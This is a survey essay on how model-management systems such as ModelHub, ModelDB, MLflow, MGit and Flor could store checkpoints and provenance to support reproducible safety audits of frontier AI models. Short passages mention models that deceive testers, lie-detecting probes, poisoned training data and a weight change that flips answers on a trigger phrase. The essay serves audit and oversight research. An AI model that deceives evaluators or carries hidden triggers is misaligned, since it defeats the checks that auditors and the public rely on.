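# Tracking and querying trained models: what data management research offers safety audits

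## What an auditor needs to know about a trained model

Model management is the part of database research that deals with storing, describing and querying trained machine-learning models. Over the past decade, researchers have built systems that keep many versions of a model, record how developers trained it, save its internal activity and let users query all of this information. The usual users are engineers with too many models to keep track of. An auditor of a frontier AI model (one at or near the best performance of its day) needs much of the same information to check a company's claims about the model's safety in a way that others can verify.

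### What training leaves behind

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. Its architecture fixes the operations and their order, and its weights, also called parameters, are the learned numbers used in them. Training sets the weights over many steps. At each step, the training program runs a batch of examples through the network and computes a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. It then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. The program periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. It also logs the loss and the settings.

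Using the model also produces activations, the intermediate numbers its layers compute while processing an input. These disappear unless somebody stores them. Testing the model produces evaluation results, and a complete evaluation log holds the model version, settings, prompts, outputs and scores of one test run.

Apertus, an open language-model project led by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS, gives an idea of how much material accumulates. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team further trained two earlier models, with 8 and 70 billion weights, on roughly 4 trillion and 2 trillion tokens respectively (pieces of words, images and sound). Several rounds of fine-tuning followed, each of which trained a model further and produced a new one derived from it. The project publishes the weights at each main stage, along with intermediate checkpoints,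 data, code and test software, and few developers publish nearly as much.

A checkpoint that holds only weights is enough to run a model, but not to resume its training as though it had never been interrupted. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists what else a full training state must contain: the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each weight, its step counters, its position in the step-size schedule, the state of the random-number generator and the position in the training data. If any of these is missing, the resumed run can diverge from the original even though the weights look plausible. *SwaFlow* (2026), an open suite of language models, includes 386 such full states and the order of the training data, so anyone can resume training from any of them.

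### What a database adds to a folder of files

A folder can hold everything described so far. A database adds a schema, which defines what kinds of record exist and what each must contain. For instance, a schema can require every checkpoint to have a parent model and a dataset. A database also adds an index, which lets the system find matching records without opening every file, and a query language. The best-known query language, SQL, is declarative, which means the user specifies the result and the system determines how to compute it. A database can also keep provenance, which is the record of the data, code, settings, steps and people that produced something. Lineage is the part of provenance that records which models and datasets a model descends from.

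*Model Lakes* (Pal, Bau and Miller, 2025) gives the sample query "Find all models trained on this corpus of US Supreme Court cases". No database can answer that unless somebody recorded the training data. A schema can show that this information is missing but cannot supply it, and public collections are missing a lot of information. *ML-Asset Management* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face holds over 1.5 million models, and that more than half have no model card, the standard page of documentation.

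### Three viewpoints on a model

Collections of this kind, large and varied and unevenly documented, are what Pal and colleagues call model lakes. Before turning to the tasks of managing one, they set out three viewpoints from which anyone can study a model, and they write the model as a list of five parts:

M = (D, A, f\*, θ, p<sub>θ</sub>)

A model's *history* consists of the training data D and the training algorithm A, including any later fine-tuning or editing. The *intrinsic* viewpoint covers the architecture f\*, which defines a family of possible functions, and the weights θ, which pick one function from that family. The *extrinsic* viewpoint is the model's observable behaviour p<sub>θ</sub>; for a classifier, this is the probability it gives to each label y for an input x.

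Every model has all five parts, but an observer may be able to see only some of them. A customer who uses a model over the internet sees its behaviour. Someone who downloads the weights can also inspect its internal composition, but may still know almost nothing about its history. How certain an answer can be depends on what the observer can see. For example, an auditor who has D can check directly whether the training data contained a certain document. Without D, the auditor can only estimate the answer using membership inference, a family of techniques that use a model's responses to assess whether it was trained on a given item.

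The scheme describes only one model at one moment, which limits its use in audits. An auditor usually has to work out how a series of checkpoints and a running service relate to one another.

### When an audit is reproducible

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues also want other auditors with the unredacted report and the same access to be able to reproduce the key steps and reach similar conclusions.

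"Reproduce" has a fairly settled meaning in computing. The Association for Computing Machinery, the field's main professional society, says in *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) that a result has been reproduced when a different team obtains it, to a stated precision, with the same setup. If the second team builds its own setup, the result has been replicated. *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a report by the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, considers it reasonable to expect bit-for-bit identical results from most computations, but accepts a range of variation where the numerical behaviour justifies it.

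A safety audit is reproducible if a second qualified party could recompute its findings, within a stated tolerance, using the retained records and the same access. This does not require publication. Reproducible findings can still be wrong. As the National Academies point out, a second researcher who reruns faulty code will get the same wrong answer, but that researcher does have the chance to find the fault.

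People often confuse three activities that require different records. One is repeating a test on the same model, which requires the weights (or access to them), the prompts, the settings and the scoring method.

Another check is to recompute an analysis from stored outputs, which does not require running the model. *Rewarding Success as Risk* (2026), an audit of a safety leaderboard for robot-control models, includes scripts that rebuilt every reported figure from records of more than 16,000 individual test episodes. The results matched the audited outputs exactly, except for one count that required the full run history. This kind of check takes little compute and can be exact, but it cannot detect whether someone altered the stored outputs before the analysis.

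Retraining the model is by far the most expensive of the three, and often the least informative for a safety audit. Unless the second run reproduces every random choice and every rounding, it ends with different weights. The auditor then learns something about the training recipe but not much about the particular model the public is using.

### Five audit questions

The simplest question is whether the tested weights are the deployed ones, which is a question of *identity*. Anyone who holds both files can answer it in minutes by computing a hash of each, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, and comparing the two. The comparison can also reveal matches that are not evident from the names. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports that the main released version of OLMo 2 1B Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, is identical to the checkpoint labelled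 step 2000, while the 13B version matches step 360. An outsider who reaches a closed model over the internet has no file to hash. Even when the weights match, the surrounding software also affects behaviour, so Brundage and colleagues ask auditors to verify that the evaluated system matches the deployed one in configuration and context of use. They also warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

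A model's *history* is the data, code and steps that produced its weights. Xia and colleagues study a client who pays an outside provider to fine-tune a model. The provider might skip steps or change the settings, then deliver a working model and a believable loss curve, neither of which would reveal the deviation. Their protocol makes the provider commit to a hashed record of every training step, save full training states at intervals and seal the whole collection. A random draw selects the steps to check only after the collection is sealed. For each selected step, the auditor restores the nearest earlier state, reruns the training up to that step and compares the result with the record.

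The rerun is what carries the weight here. A hash prevents later edits, but a provider can hash a false record as easily as a true one. In tests on models of 7 to 14 billion weights, replay reproduced 2,100 training steps bit for bit. How much a partial check catches is a matter of counting. If k of N steps would fail the check and the auditor draws s of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

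P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from n. With 200 steps and 10 checks, a single bad step has a 5% chance of discovery, and ten bad steps have about 41%. Steering the checks towards steps with unusual logs helps against some kinds of cheating and not others. In 200-step runs the suspicious group contained 9 of 15 tampered learning rates (the size of each weight adjustment) but only 1 of 15 skipped updates.

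These were short fine-tuning runs that trained only a small set of added weights, so they were much smaller than the full training of a frontier model. The auditor also had to see the data. Replay cannot show that the agreed data were harmless, because a faithful run on a poisoned dataset passes.

An auditor who has examined one version of a model will want to know what has *changed* in the next version and whether the findings still hold. The smaller Apertus model went through a final round of fine-tuning on the project's charter, a published statement of the principles meant to guide the model's behaviour. Xu and colleagues released the checkpoints from before and after this round, so anyone can compare them and isolate its effect. Subtracting one checkpoint's weights from the other's gives the exact change in each weight but very little information about behaviour. An auditor can compare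 behaviour by running the same tests on both checkpoints, but the results cover only the inputs tried.

For safety claims about a model's *internals*, an auditor needs to know whether someone else can recompute what is claimed about its activations. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks, called probes, to tell lies from honest replies in four open language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. They gave the probes first the reply text, then the word probabilities, then the activations of one layer after another, working inward from the output. Access to the layer nearest the output was crucial, but access to deeper layers was not. More access did not always help the probes detect kinds of lie that were absent from their training data. To confirm such a result, a second party would need several things that a published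 accuracy figure does not include: the activations (or the weights and exact inputs to regenerate them), the labels that mark each reply as a lie or not, the choice of layers, and the probe itself.

The last question is *repetition*, or whether someone else can rerun the test and get the same result. A language model normally draws each token at random according to the probabilities it computes. At a "temperature" setting of zero, it always takes the most probable token, but its output can still vary between runs. *GYROval* (2026) cites an experiment in which the company Thinking Machines Lab ran a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions.

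Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this nondeterminism to rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can affect the sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and the order of additions depends on the size of the batch. When two candidate tokens are nearly tied, a tiny numerical difference can change which one is picked, and the rest of the text may then differ too.

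In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) measured how often batch size changes a model's output. In one small model, raising the batch size from 1 to 32 changed 62 of 32,640 token choices, or 0.19%. Small rates add up over a long answer. On a set of school mathematics problems, 53.8% of answers differed somewhere without the paper's partial remedy. The numerical differences vanished at certain input lengths, so a laboratory that tested only at those lengths would wrongly conclude that it had no problem.

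Software that keeps the order of additions the same whatever the batch size eliminates this variation, and all 1,000 of the Thinking Machines runs agreed when they used it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that this approach slows SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, by about 34% on average.

How much this kind of noise matters depends on the finding. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) concludes that differences between models' benchmark scores more likely reflect the models themselves than the noise. An auditor can therefore accept a modest tolerance in an average over thousands of prompts, but a finding that rests on one alarming transcript needs either an exact rerun or a preserved original.

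Missing materials are probably the more common obstacle. To check a claim that a model refuses 94% of harmful prompts, an outsider needs the prompts, the scoring rules, the procedure for judging answers and the exact model version. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) finds that developers typically withhold the prompts and leave out the instructions to raters. Nobody can later recompute what a company has not kept, whether by choice or because no law required the company to keep it.

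### Systems built for other purposes

Few of the systems that might supply these records began as tools for auditors. Wang and colleagues mention auditability and trust, but most of the problems they set out to solve are practical, such as maintenance costs, datasets and models that nobody reuses, and slow workflows. Pal and colleagues discuss auditing in one paragraph, as one of several possible applications, and sketch a questionnaire that the system would fill in as a draft.

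The difference in purpose affects design. Developers can generally trust their own logs, but an auditor has to allow for a company that has a reason to deceive. A quick approximate answer may be enough for finding a bug, but an auditor who relies on one must know how large the error could be. Developers can also delete old checkpoints to save space, and an investigator may ask for one of them a year later. A system that works well for its intended users may therefore answer only one of the five questions, and the case for using it in an audit has to rest on what it stores and who controls the record.

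## ModelHub: storing and querying many versions of a model's weights

Weights take up far more space than a model's other records, and developers who run short of storage often delete old checkpoints. *Towards Unified Data and Lifecycle Management for Deep Learning* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes ModelHub, a system that reduces the space needed to keep them. At the time, people who built models commonly tracked their work in a spreadsheet that pointed to temporary folders of scripts, checkpoints and logs. The University of Maryland team replaced the folders with a repository modelled on git, the tool programmers use to keep versions of source code. ModelHub has a command-line program called dlv, a query language called DQL and an archive for the weights. The team designed and tested it mainly with image classifiers.

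### The tables and commands

Each version of a model is a row in a relational table:

model_version(name, id, N, W, M, F)

The name is for human readers, and the system generates the id to distinguish versions with the same name. N is the network, which two tables describe as a graph, one listing the layers and the other the connections between them. W is the weights. M is metadata that ModelHub extracts from the training logs, such as the settings, the loss and accuracy, and the learning rate at various points. F lists the associated files, including scripts, configurations and datasets. A separate table, parent(base, derived, commit), records which version came from which. ModelHub keeps the small data in an ordinary database and puts only W in the archive, so most searches don't read the weights.

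Miao and colleagues explain that a link in the parent table means only that the user checked in one version as an update of another. The system does not require a description of the update. These links are enough to keep a project organized, but they are weak evidence about a model's history. Other systems record the training process in more detail.

Users can explore the repository with four dlv commands. `dlv list` prints the versions with their notes and parents. `dlv desc` describes one version, including its layers, memory use, running time and results during training, and can draw its weights and activations. `dlv diff` puts the descriptions of several versions side by side. `dlv eval` runs a stored model on chosen data and returns its accuracy and, on request, its activations. An auditor comparing two versions would probably start with `dlv diff`, but would need `dlv eval` to see what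 the models do.

### A DQL query

DQL borrows the syntax of SQL and treats the repository as one table of model versions. One of the published queries looks for variants of AlexNet, a well-known image classifier:

| Clause | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| `select m1` | Return model versions, calling each one m1 |
| `where m1.name like "alexnet_%"` | The name starts with "alexnet" and continues with anything |
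| `and m1.creation_time > "2015-11-22"` | The user created the version after 22 November 2015 |
| `and m1["conv[1,3,5]"].next has POOL("MAX")` | Among the layers directly after convolution layers 1, 3 and 5, there is max pooling |

A convolution layer scans an image for small patterns, and a max-pooling layer keeps the strongest response in each small patch. The query's first conditions are ordinary SQL, but the last one follows an edge in the network graph, which would be awkward to write in SQL alone.

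The rest of DQL is for making models. `slice` cuts out part of a network, `construct` adds or removes layers, and `evaluate` trains the candidates and drops the bad ones early. One example query trains models on two datasets with learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and keeps the five with the lowest loss after 100 iterations. An auditor could use `select` to find every version from a certain month with a certain design. None of the published operators finds versions that respond differently to the same input.

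### How the archive stores weights

ModelHub's archive first splits each weight into bytes, four for a standard 32-bit number. The high-order byte gives the sign and rough size, and the others add finer detail. Weights in a trained network tend to have similar sizes, so the high-order bytes repeat a lot and compress well, while the low-order bytes look almost random. ModelHub stores each byte position separately and can move the low-order bytes to slower, remote storage.

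It then looks for versions it can store as differences from other versions, a technique called delta encoding. Successive checkpoints from one training run usually have similar weights, and so do a model and its fine-tuned descendants. The difference between two similar matrices is mostly small numbers, which take less space.

Deltas save storage but make retrieval slower, because the system has to rebuild the base version before applying the difference. ModelHub represents this trade-off as a *matrix storage graph*, in which each weight matrix is a point and one extra point stands for an empty matrix. A line from the empty matrix to a weight matrix means storing that matrix whole (materialising it), and a line between two weight matrices means storing a delta. Each line is labelled with the storage space it uses and the work needed to recreate the matrix. A storage plan is a set of lines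 that connects every matrix to the empty one.

Miao and colleagues give an example with two checkpoints, the first with two matrices and the second with three. The plan that uses the least storage keeps the first checkpoint whole and the second as three deltas. Its storage cost is 19, and the recreation cost of the second checkpoint is 7.5. If the user limits that recreation cost to 6, the best plan stores two of the second checkpoint's matrices whole and the third as a delta. This raises the storage cost to 24 and lowers the recreation cost to 6.

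The limit applies to a whole checkpoint because a model cannot run with some of its layers missing. Formally, the system minimises total storage subject to a limit θ<sub>i</sub> on the cost of recreating each checkpoint s<sub>i</sub>:

minimise C<sub>s</sub>(P) subject to C<sub>r</sub>(P, s<sub>i</sub>) ≤ θ<sub>i</sub> for every i

where P is the plan, C<sub>s</sub> its storage cost and C<sub>r</sub> its recreation cost. A simpler system could give each matrix its own limit, but then it might store one matrix whole when another in the same checkpoint had time to spare. The grouped problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case quickly. ModelHub uses two approximate methods. One starts from the smallest plan and swaps lines until every checkpoint is within its limit, and the other builds a plan up from the cheapest lines.

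The last part of the design is progressive evaluation, which runs a model before all of its bytes have arrived. The high-order bytes confine each weight to a range. ModelHub carries these ranges through the layers to compute the lowest and highest possible score for each label. If "cat" must score between 4.1 and 4.6 and every other label must score below 3.9, the answer is "cat" whatever the missing bytes contain. If the score ranges overlap, the system fetches the next byte of each weight and recomputes them.

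### What the experiments found

Storing weights exactly saved only a modest amount of space. For a fine-tuned version of VGG, another image classifier, Miao and colleagues found that ordinary compression reduced the weights to 92.8% of their original size. Splitting the bytes reduced this to 83.9%, and adding delta encoding reduced it to 76.9%. Lossy methods saved much more. Shifting all the numbers in a matrix to a common scale, which discards some detail, reduced the weights to 36.6% when combined with delta encoding and split bytes. Cruder rounding made models about 20 times smaller without a significant loss of accuracy.

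Storing deltas saved space for neighbouring checkpoints and for fine-tuned models. For models with similar designs that were trained separately, storing each one whole often took less space. Training the same network again from a slightly different starting point gives very different weights, so a delta between the two versions saves little space.

To test the planning methods, the team wrote a program that imitated a developer adapting VGG to recognise faces. It produced 54 model versions with 10 checkpoints each. The smallest possible plan took 68% of the space needed to store everything whole, and ModelHub's methods came close to it under fairly tight retrieval limits. The baseline, an older algorithm called LAST that cannot treat a checkpoint's matrices as a group, did comparably well only when the retrieval limit was more than three times the lowest achievable value.

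Retrieval speeds were less impressive. Reading matrices one at a time, the system took 3.5 seconds to load a checkpoint stored whole and 8.5 seconds under the smallest plan. A compromise plan with a limit of 1.6 times the minimum cost took 8.1 seconds, which barely helped anyone who wanted the exact weights. Most of the gain came from reading only part of each weight, which took 3.2 seconds for two bytes and 1.6 seconds for one.

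On three image classifiers, progressive evaluation needed the low-order bytes for only a very small share of test images. Language models, which the team did not test, are a harder case because they choose from many thousands of tokens, hundreds of times per answer, while a classifier makes one choice per image. Whenever two tokens are nearly tied, their ranges of possible scores will overlap and the system will have to fetch more bytes.

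### Full copy, update or recipe

ModelHub's design favours fast retrieval. An investigator may have the opposite need if models are saved constantly but retrieved only after something goes wrong. Strassenburg, Tolovski and Rabl designed the software library MMlib for this pattern in *Efficiently Managing Deep Learning Models in a Distributed Environment* (2022). MMlib can save a derived model as a full copy, as only the layers that changed, or as a recipe for repeating the training. The recipe consists of the code, settings, random seeds, data and a detailed description of the hardware and software.

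Their tests used image classifiers. Strassenburg, Kupfer and colleagues, in *Efficient Multi-Model Management* (2023), adapted the three methods to a car battery with 5,000 cells, each with its own tiny model. In every round of updates, 5% of the models changed completely and another 5% changed partly.

| | Full copy | Stored update | Stored recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 classifier, all layers retrained | About 240 MB | Almost no saving | About 70% smaller |
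| ResNet-152, last layer retrained | About 240 MB | 95.6% smaller | About 70% smaller |
| 5,000 battery models, one round | About 100 MB | 86% smaller | Over 99% smaller |
| Retrieving a model | Load it | Load the base and apply each update | Load the base and repeat each round of training |

The recipe's size depends mostly on the training data. For MobileNetV2, a small classifier of about 14 MB, the recipe took up about 72 MB because it included the training images. The battery recipes were tiny because they only referenced data that Strassenburg and colleagues assumed someone else was storing, so the models could not be rebuilt from them if that data were lost.

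Recovering models from recipes is also slow. In a test run with realistic amounts of training, the battery models took about 6 hours to recover after one round of updates, 12 after two and 18 after three. Optimised software would shorten this, but the time would still grow with each round. Recovery from stored updates also depends on a chain of earlier models, but it is much faster. In the 2022 tests, the recovery time for a fully retrained MobileNetV2 would have doubled only with a chain of 18 earlier models.

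Strassenburg and colleagues built a tool that checks whether training would repeat exactly by running a model twice and comparing the numbers layer by layer. Most of the popular image models they tried passed. Deterministic training made little difference to the speed of two larger networks, but it more than doubled the time a smaller network took for one phase of training. The machines in these tests had identical hardware and software. An auditor with different chips could follow the recipe correctly and still get different weights.

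The advantage of a recipe over a copy is that someone who follows it and gets the same weights has also confirmed how the model was made. This requires the developer to have recorded a hash of the original weights to check the result against.

### MGit and its family tree

*MGit* (Hao, Mendoza and colleagues, 2023) extends the git idea to whole families of models. Each node in its lineage graph is a model. A provenance edge connects a model to one derived from it, and a version edge connects successive versions of the same model. A model can also carry a set of tests and a creation function, which is code that builds the model from its parents. When a parent changes, MGit can use the creation functions to build new versions of all its descendants. MGit can also guess a model's parent from the model's structure and weights, and it placed 22 of 23 public language models correctly.

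For audits, the most useful feature may be test bisection, which looks for the first model in a chain that fails a test. The system tests the middle model, discards the half that cannot contain the first failure and repeats. With 200 checkpoints, this takes about 8 tests instead of up to 200. In the short chains that Hao and colleagues tried, bisection was at most 1.5 times faster. It also assumes that a failure persists once it appears. If a model starts giving dangerous answers at checkpoint 60, stops at 90 and starts again at 150, bisection may report 150 instead of 60.

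MGit reduces storage by up to seven times, but what it gives back is not quite what the user put in. It computes a hash of each weight matrix and stores identical matrices once, which is exact. In four of the five test collections, this alone made the collection at most 5% smaller. Most of the saving in those collections comes from rounded deltas:

Δ<sub>stored</sub> = ⌊Δ / (2 log(1 + ε)) + 0.5⌋

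Δ is the change in a weight, ε is an error limit with a default of 0.0001, and the brackets mean rounding down. At the default, any change smaller than about 0.0001 becomes zero. MGit rejects the compressed version if accuracy on the registered tests falls too far. This protects the developer's accuracy scores, but compression could still erase a small change that affects untested behaviour.

### Compressing families of language models

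Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* that Hugging Face told them lossy storage was unacceptable for its collection. They found that fine-tuned models took up over 99% of the space used by the Hugging Face language models they could classify, although each differed only slightly from its base model.

The system first uses hashes to find and remove duplicate files, then duplicate weight matrices. It then compares each remaining model with its base bit by bit using XOR, which gives 0 where two bits agree and 1 where they differ. Related models produce long runs of zeros, which ordinary compression can shrink. The early version of the paper reports that this halved the storage for 1,742 models. The final version, *ZipLLM* (2026), reports a reduction of 54%.

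XOR compares numbers bit by bit, and two numbers can be close in value but have very different bits, just as 0.999 and 1.000 have different digits. This may help explain why subtraction beat XOR in ModelHub's tests. *ULPack* (Srinivasan Ashok, 2026) gives an example in which neighbouring 16-bit numbers differ in 11 bits. ULPack avoids the problem by counting how many representable numbers lie between the old weight and the new one. It also uses the size of the old weight to predict the size of the change, so the change takes less space to encode.

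ULPack reproduces every checkpoint exactly. It reduced checkpoints of BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights, to 51% of their size on average, though the test covered only one of the model's files. Compression improved as training stabilized. Deltas for Pythia-70M, a small model, fell from 84% of full size to 52% over the course of training. Reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for outputs that score well, changed the weights so little that checkpoints shrank to 4.5% of full size, though that figure comes from only three pairs of checkpoints of a single model with 1 billion weights. Most of the data left after compression is low-order bits that look random, so lossless compression may not be able to shrink checkpoints much further.

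Lossy methods can shrink checkpoints further. *BitSnap* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that one technique made checkpoints 16 times smaller with no loss of model accuracy. Preserving accuracy may be enough for restarting a crashed run, but an auditor who needs the same weights should ask whether the restored file has the original hash.

### The arithmetic for a frontier model

A model with 1 trillion weights at 2 bytes each takes up 2 TB per checkpoint, or 400 TB for 200 checkpoints. Storing one full copy and 199 deltas would take about 206 TB if the deltas compressed as well as BLOOM's. For 200 checkpoints of reinforcement learning, at the 4.5% rate, the total would be about 20 TB. Both estimates extrapolate from much smaller tests, and checkpoints further apart in training would compress less well.

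Retrieval would be slow. ULPack decodes 0.3 to 0.55 GB per second on one mid-range GPU, so each 2 TB delta would take one to two hours, and recovering the last checkpoint would require decoding 199 deltas in sequence. Storing every twentieth checkpoint whole cuts the longest chain to 19 deltas and raises total storage only to about 215 TB. Many GPUs could also share the decoding. ModelHub trades storage space against the time needed to recreate a model, and at this scale a few extra full copies are worth the space.

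Developers who also want to resume training need more storage, because ModelHub's archive keeps only the weights. Adam, a common training method, also maintains two running averages for every weight. With 4 bytes for each average and a 4-byte master copy of the weight, a full state takes 12 TB, and 200 of them take 2,400 TB. Srinivasan Ashok did not test ULPack on this extra data, so the savings on weights may not carry over.

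A developer could keep ten full states and store the other 190 checkpoints as deltas, which would take about 315 TB. But replaying a single step as Xia and colleagues propose could then require rerunning up to a tenth of the training, which for a frontier model would probably cost far more than the disks.

### What a difference in weights can show

An archive helps with the identity question if it returns exactly the bits that were stored. MMlib, ZipLLM and ULPack do this, as does ModelHub when the user chooses exact storage, but MGit does not when it uses rounded deltas. ModelHub's version table has no column for a hash of the weights, so its id is only a label. MMlib hashes every layer and arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree, in which each entry is a hash of the two below it. Two models have the same weights if the top entries of their trees match, and otherwise a search down the trees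 finds the changed layers. When the last two layers of a 64-layer model have changed, this search takes 13 comparisons instead of 64.

Companies often serve a model at lower precision than they trained it. If the archive holds 16-bit weights and the servers run an 8-bit version, the two hashes won't match. *QStore* (Shah, Li and Park, 2025) stores several precisions of a model together, using up to 2.2 times less space. An auditor could also repeat the conversion from the archived weights and hash the result, if the conversion is deterministic. The auditor would still need a hash from the running service.

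To show what changed between two versions of a model, an archive has to supply all the bytes of their weights. In the models that Wang, Lan and colleagues studied, most of the bits that fine-tuning changed were low-order ones. Comparing only the high-order bytes, as ModelHub does to save work, would therefore miss most of the change.

One reason that changed weights reveal so little about behaviour is that large differences can have no effect. Consider a small network with two internal units:

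f(x) = a·r(ux) + b·r(vx)

where r is any fixed function. Swapping a with b and u with v can change all four weights, but the sum is the same for every x. A full-sized network has a huge number of such rearrangements.

Small differences can also matter a great deal. For a small change Δ in the weights θ, the change in an output is roughly

f(x; θ + Δ) − f(x; θ) ≈ ∇<sub>θ</sub>f(x; θ) · Δ

The gradient ∇<sub>θ</sub>f measures how sensitive the output is to each weight. It depends on the input x, so the same weight change Δ might have no effect on 10,000 ordinary prompts and reverse the answer on one that contains a certain phrase. The size of a delta on disk doesn't show how much it changes the model's behavior either, since it measures how well the change compresses.

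An auditor who has exact copies of the two checkpoints can run the same tests on both, and can also replace some layers of the new model with the same layers from the old one and test it again. If the dangerous answers stop, those layers are involved, although the cause may be how they interact with the rest of the network.

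## ModelDB, MLflow and Flor: recording how a model was trained

Comparing two checkpoints can show that a model changed, but not what data, code or settings changed it. Somebody has to record those during training. For *MODELDB* (2016), Vartak, Subramanyam and colleagues interviewed data scientists at companies ranging from social media firms to small startups, and found that many relied on memory. They often built hundreds of models before accepting one and had no way to track the others. At one company, nobody had kept the models and results of an earlier experiment. The team came to doubt the experiment's conclusions and reran a set of expensive workflows. A later abstract by Vartak, also called *MODELDB*, mentions a company that spent a week recreating one undocumented experiment.

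### What ModelDB captures

Existing tools required users to draw each workflow in a graphical editor before running it. The interviewees found this too restrictive and were unwilling to change the software they used. ModelDB therefore works inside two popular machine-learning libraries, scikit-learn and spark.ml. Data scientists write code as usual, and ModelDB sends a record of each operation to a central database. The records cover data preparation, settings, the trained model, its scores and, if required, the training and test data.

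ModelDB stores a project as a branching sequence of actions. If a data scientist goes back two steps and tries another setting, both attempts stay in the history. Abandoned branches could matter a great deal in a safety audit. If a laboratory trained three versions of a model, found that two deceived testers and released the third, the lineage of the released model would not include the other two.

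Users can query the database in SQL or through a web page that compares models side by side. Vartak and colleagues give the example "Which models were built using an incorrect feature?", where a feature is an input variable. An auditor who learned that a dataset contained the answers to a safety test could use a similar query to find every model trained on it. Neither paper reports measurements, so it is unclear how much ModelDB slowed the work or how often it failed to record something. Automatic capture is easier in libraries with a few standard operations than in the custom code that trains a frontier model.

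### MLflow and what developers choose to log

Many similar tools followed. Schlegel and Sattler (2022), in *Management of Machine Learning Lifecycle Artifacts*, compared 64 of them. One of their criteria was whether a tool captures information automatically or needs engineers to add instructions to their code. MLflow, a widely used open-source tracker, depends heavily on added instructions such as these:

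`mlflow.log_param("learning_rate", 0.001)`

`mlflow.log_metric("loss", loss)`

The first line records a setting and the second records a measurement, usually many times per run. MLflow also stores code versions and output files, and users can search all of this later. MLflow can log some common values automatically. But if a developer deletes 2% of the training data by hand before the run starts, MLflow has no record of the deletion unless the developer adds one.

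Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance*, say that MLflow, Weights & Biases and similar trackers handle dataset versions, model versions and settings, but are not built for less standard information such as data-cleaning steps. Their list of what to record includes the person and date for each cleaning step, so an auditor would know whom to interview. In a small test, they recorded the data, cleaning steps and resulting formula of a linear regression, then followed the record in Excel and got the same formula. Unlike a neural network, a linear regression has one best answer that any correct software will find.

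Trackers also store whatever a program sends them. The instruction `log_metric("loss", 0.5)` records a loss of 0.5 even if the program never computed that number.

### One training step as a graph

Most trackers use their own formats. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, publishes a common model of provenance called PROV. It has three basic classes. An *entity* is a thing, such as a file. An *activity* is something that happens over a period of time, and an *agent* is a person, organisation or program with responsibility for it. Step 5,701 of a training run could look like this:

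| PROV statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `step_5701 used weights_5700` | The step started from the previous weights |
| `step_5701 used batch_5701` | It trained on this batch of examples |
| `step_5701 used code_v12` | It ran this version of the training code |
| `weights_5701 wasGeneratedBy step_5701` | It produced these new weights |
| `weights_5701 wasDerivedFrom weights_5700` | The new weights descend from the old ones |
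| `step_5701 wasAssociatedWith training_team` | This team was responsible for the step |

The step is an activity, the team is an agent, and everything else is an entity. Each statement is an arrow from something later to something earlier or to whoever was responsible. An auditor can follow the arrows from the final weights to find every batch and code version that contributed to them, or follow them in reverse from a poisoned batch to find every model it affected.

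A graph with this much detail for every step would be enormous, so tools normally record larger units. *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore, 2025) describes yProv4ML, a library that divides each run into stages such as training and validation, and divides those into epochs (passes through the training data). It labels each logged item as an input or an output, so anyone repeating the run can see what to supply and what the run should produce.

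The team used the library on Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, while training models with 100 million to 1.4 billion weights on satellite images, using 8 to 128 GPUs. Storing the long series of measurements in a compact numerical format shrank one provenance file from 39.82 MB to less than 3 MB. Padovani and colleagues describe the overhead as minimal but do not report how much the recording slowed training. Users cannot yet rerun an experiment from its provenance file, though the team plans to add this.

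### Flor: logging after the fact

A graph or a tracker can only return what somebody decided to record, and developers have a good reason to record little, because logging can slow training. In *Hindsight Logging for Model Training*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2021) logged summaries of a small image classifier's weights, activations and gradients four times per epoch, which added 180% to the training time. Writing the logs in the background reduced the extra time to 26%, which is still a lot for data that may never be read.

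Garcia and colleagues built Flor, which lets developers log only the basics during training and obtain other values later. They call this *hindsight logging*. Flor saves checkpoints during training. When a developer wants another value, they add a logging statement to the old code, and Flor reruns as little of the training as it can to obtain it.

The method relies on the fact that training programs usually have an outer loop over epochs and an inner loop over batches. When an inner loop finishes, Flor can save the objects the loop changed, mainly the weights and the training algorithm's running averages. On replay, Flor can load the saved result and skip the inner loop if the developer's new statement comes after it, as with a new test at the end of each epoch. If the statement is inside the loop, Flor has to run the loop again, because it saved only the final state.

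An engineer wants to know how large the gradients were in epoch 57 of a 100-epoch run that saved a checkpoint every 10 epochs but didn't log gradients. Flor loads the checkpoint from the end of epoch 50 and reruns epochs 51 to 57, which is 7 epochs of training instead of 57. To get the gradients from all 100 epochs, ten machines can each rerun a different stretch of ten. This takes about a tenth of the time of the original run but as much total computation. Running a new test on the model as it stood after epoch 50 requires no retraining.

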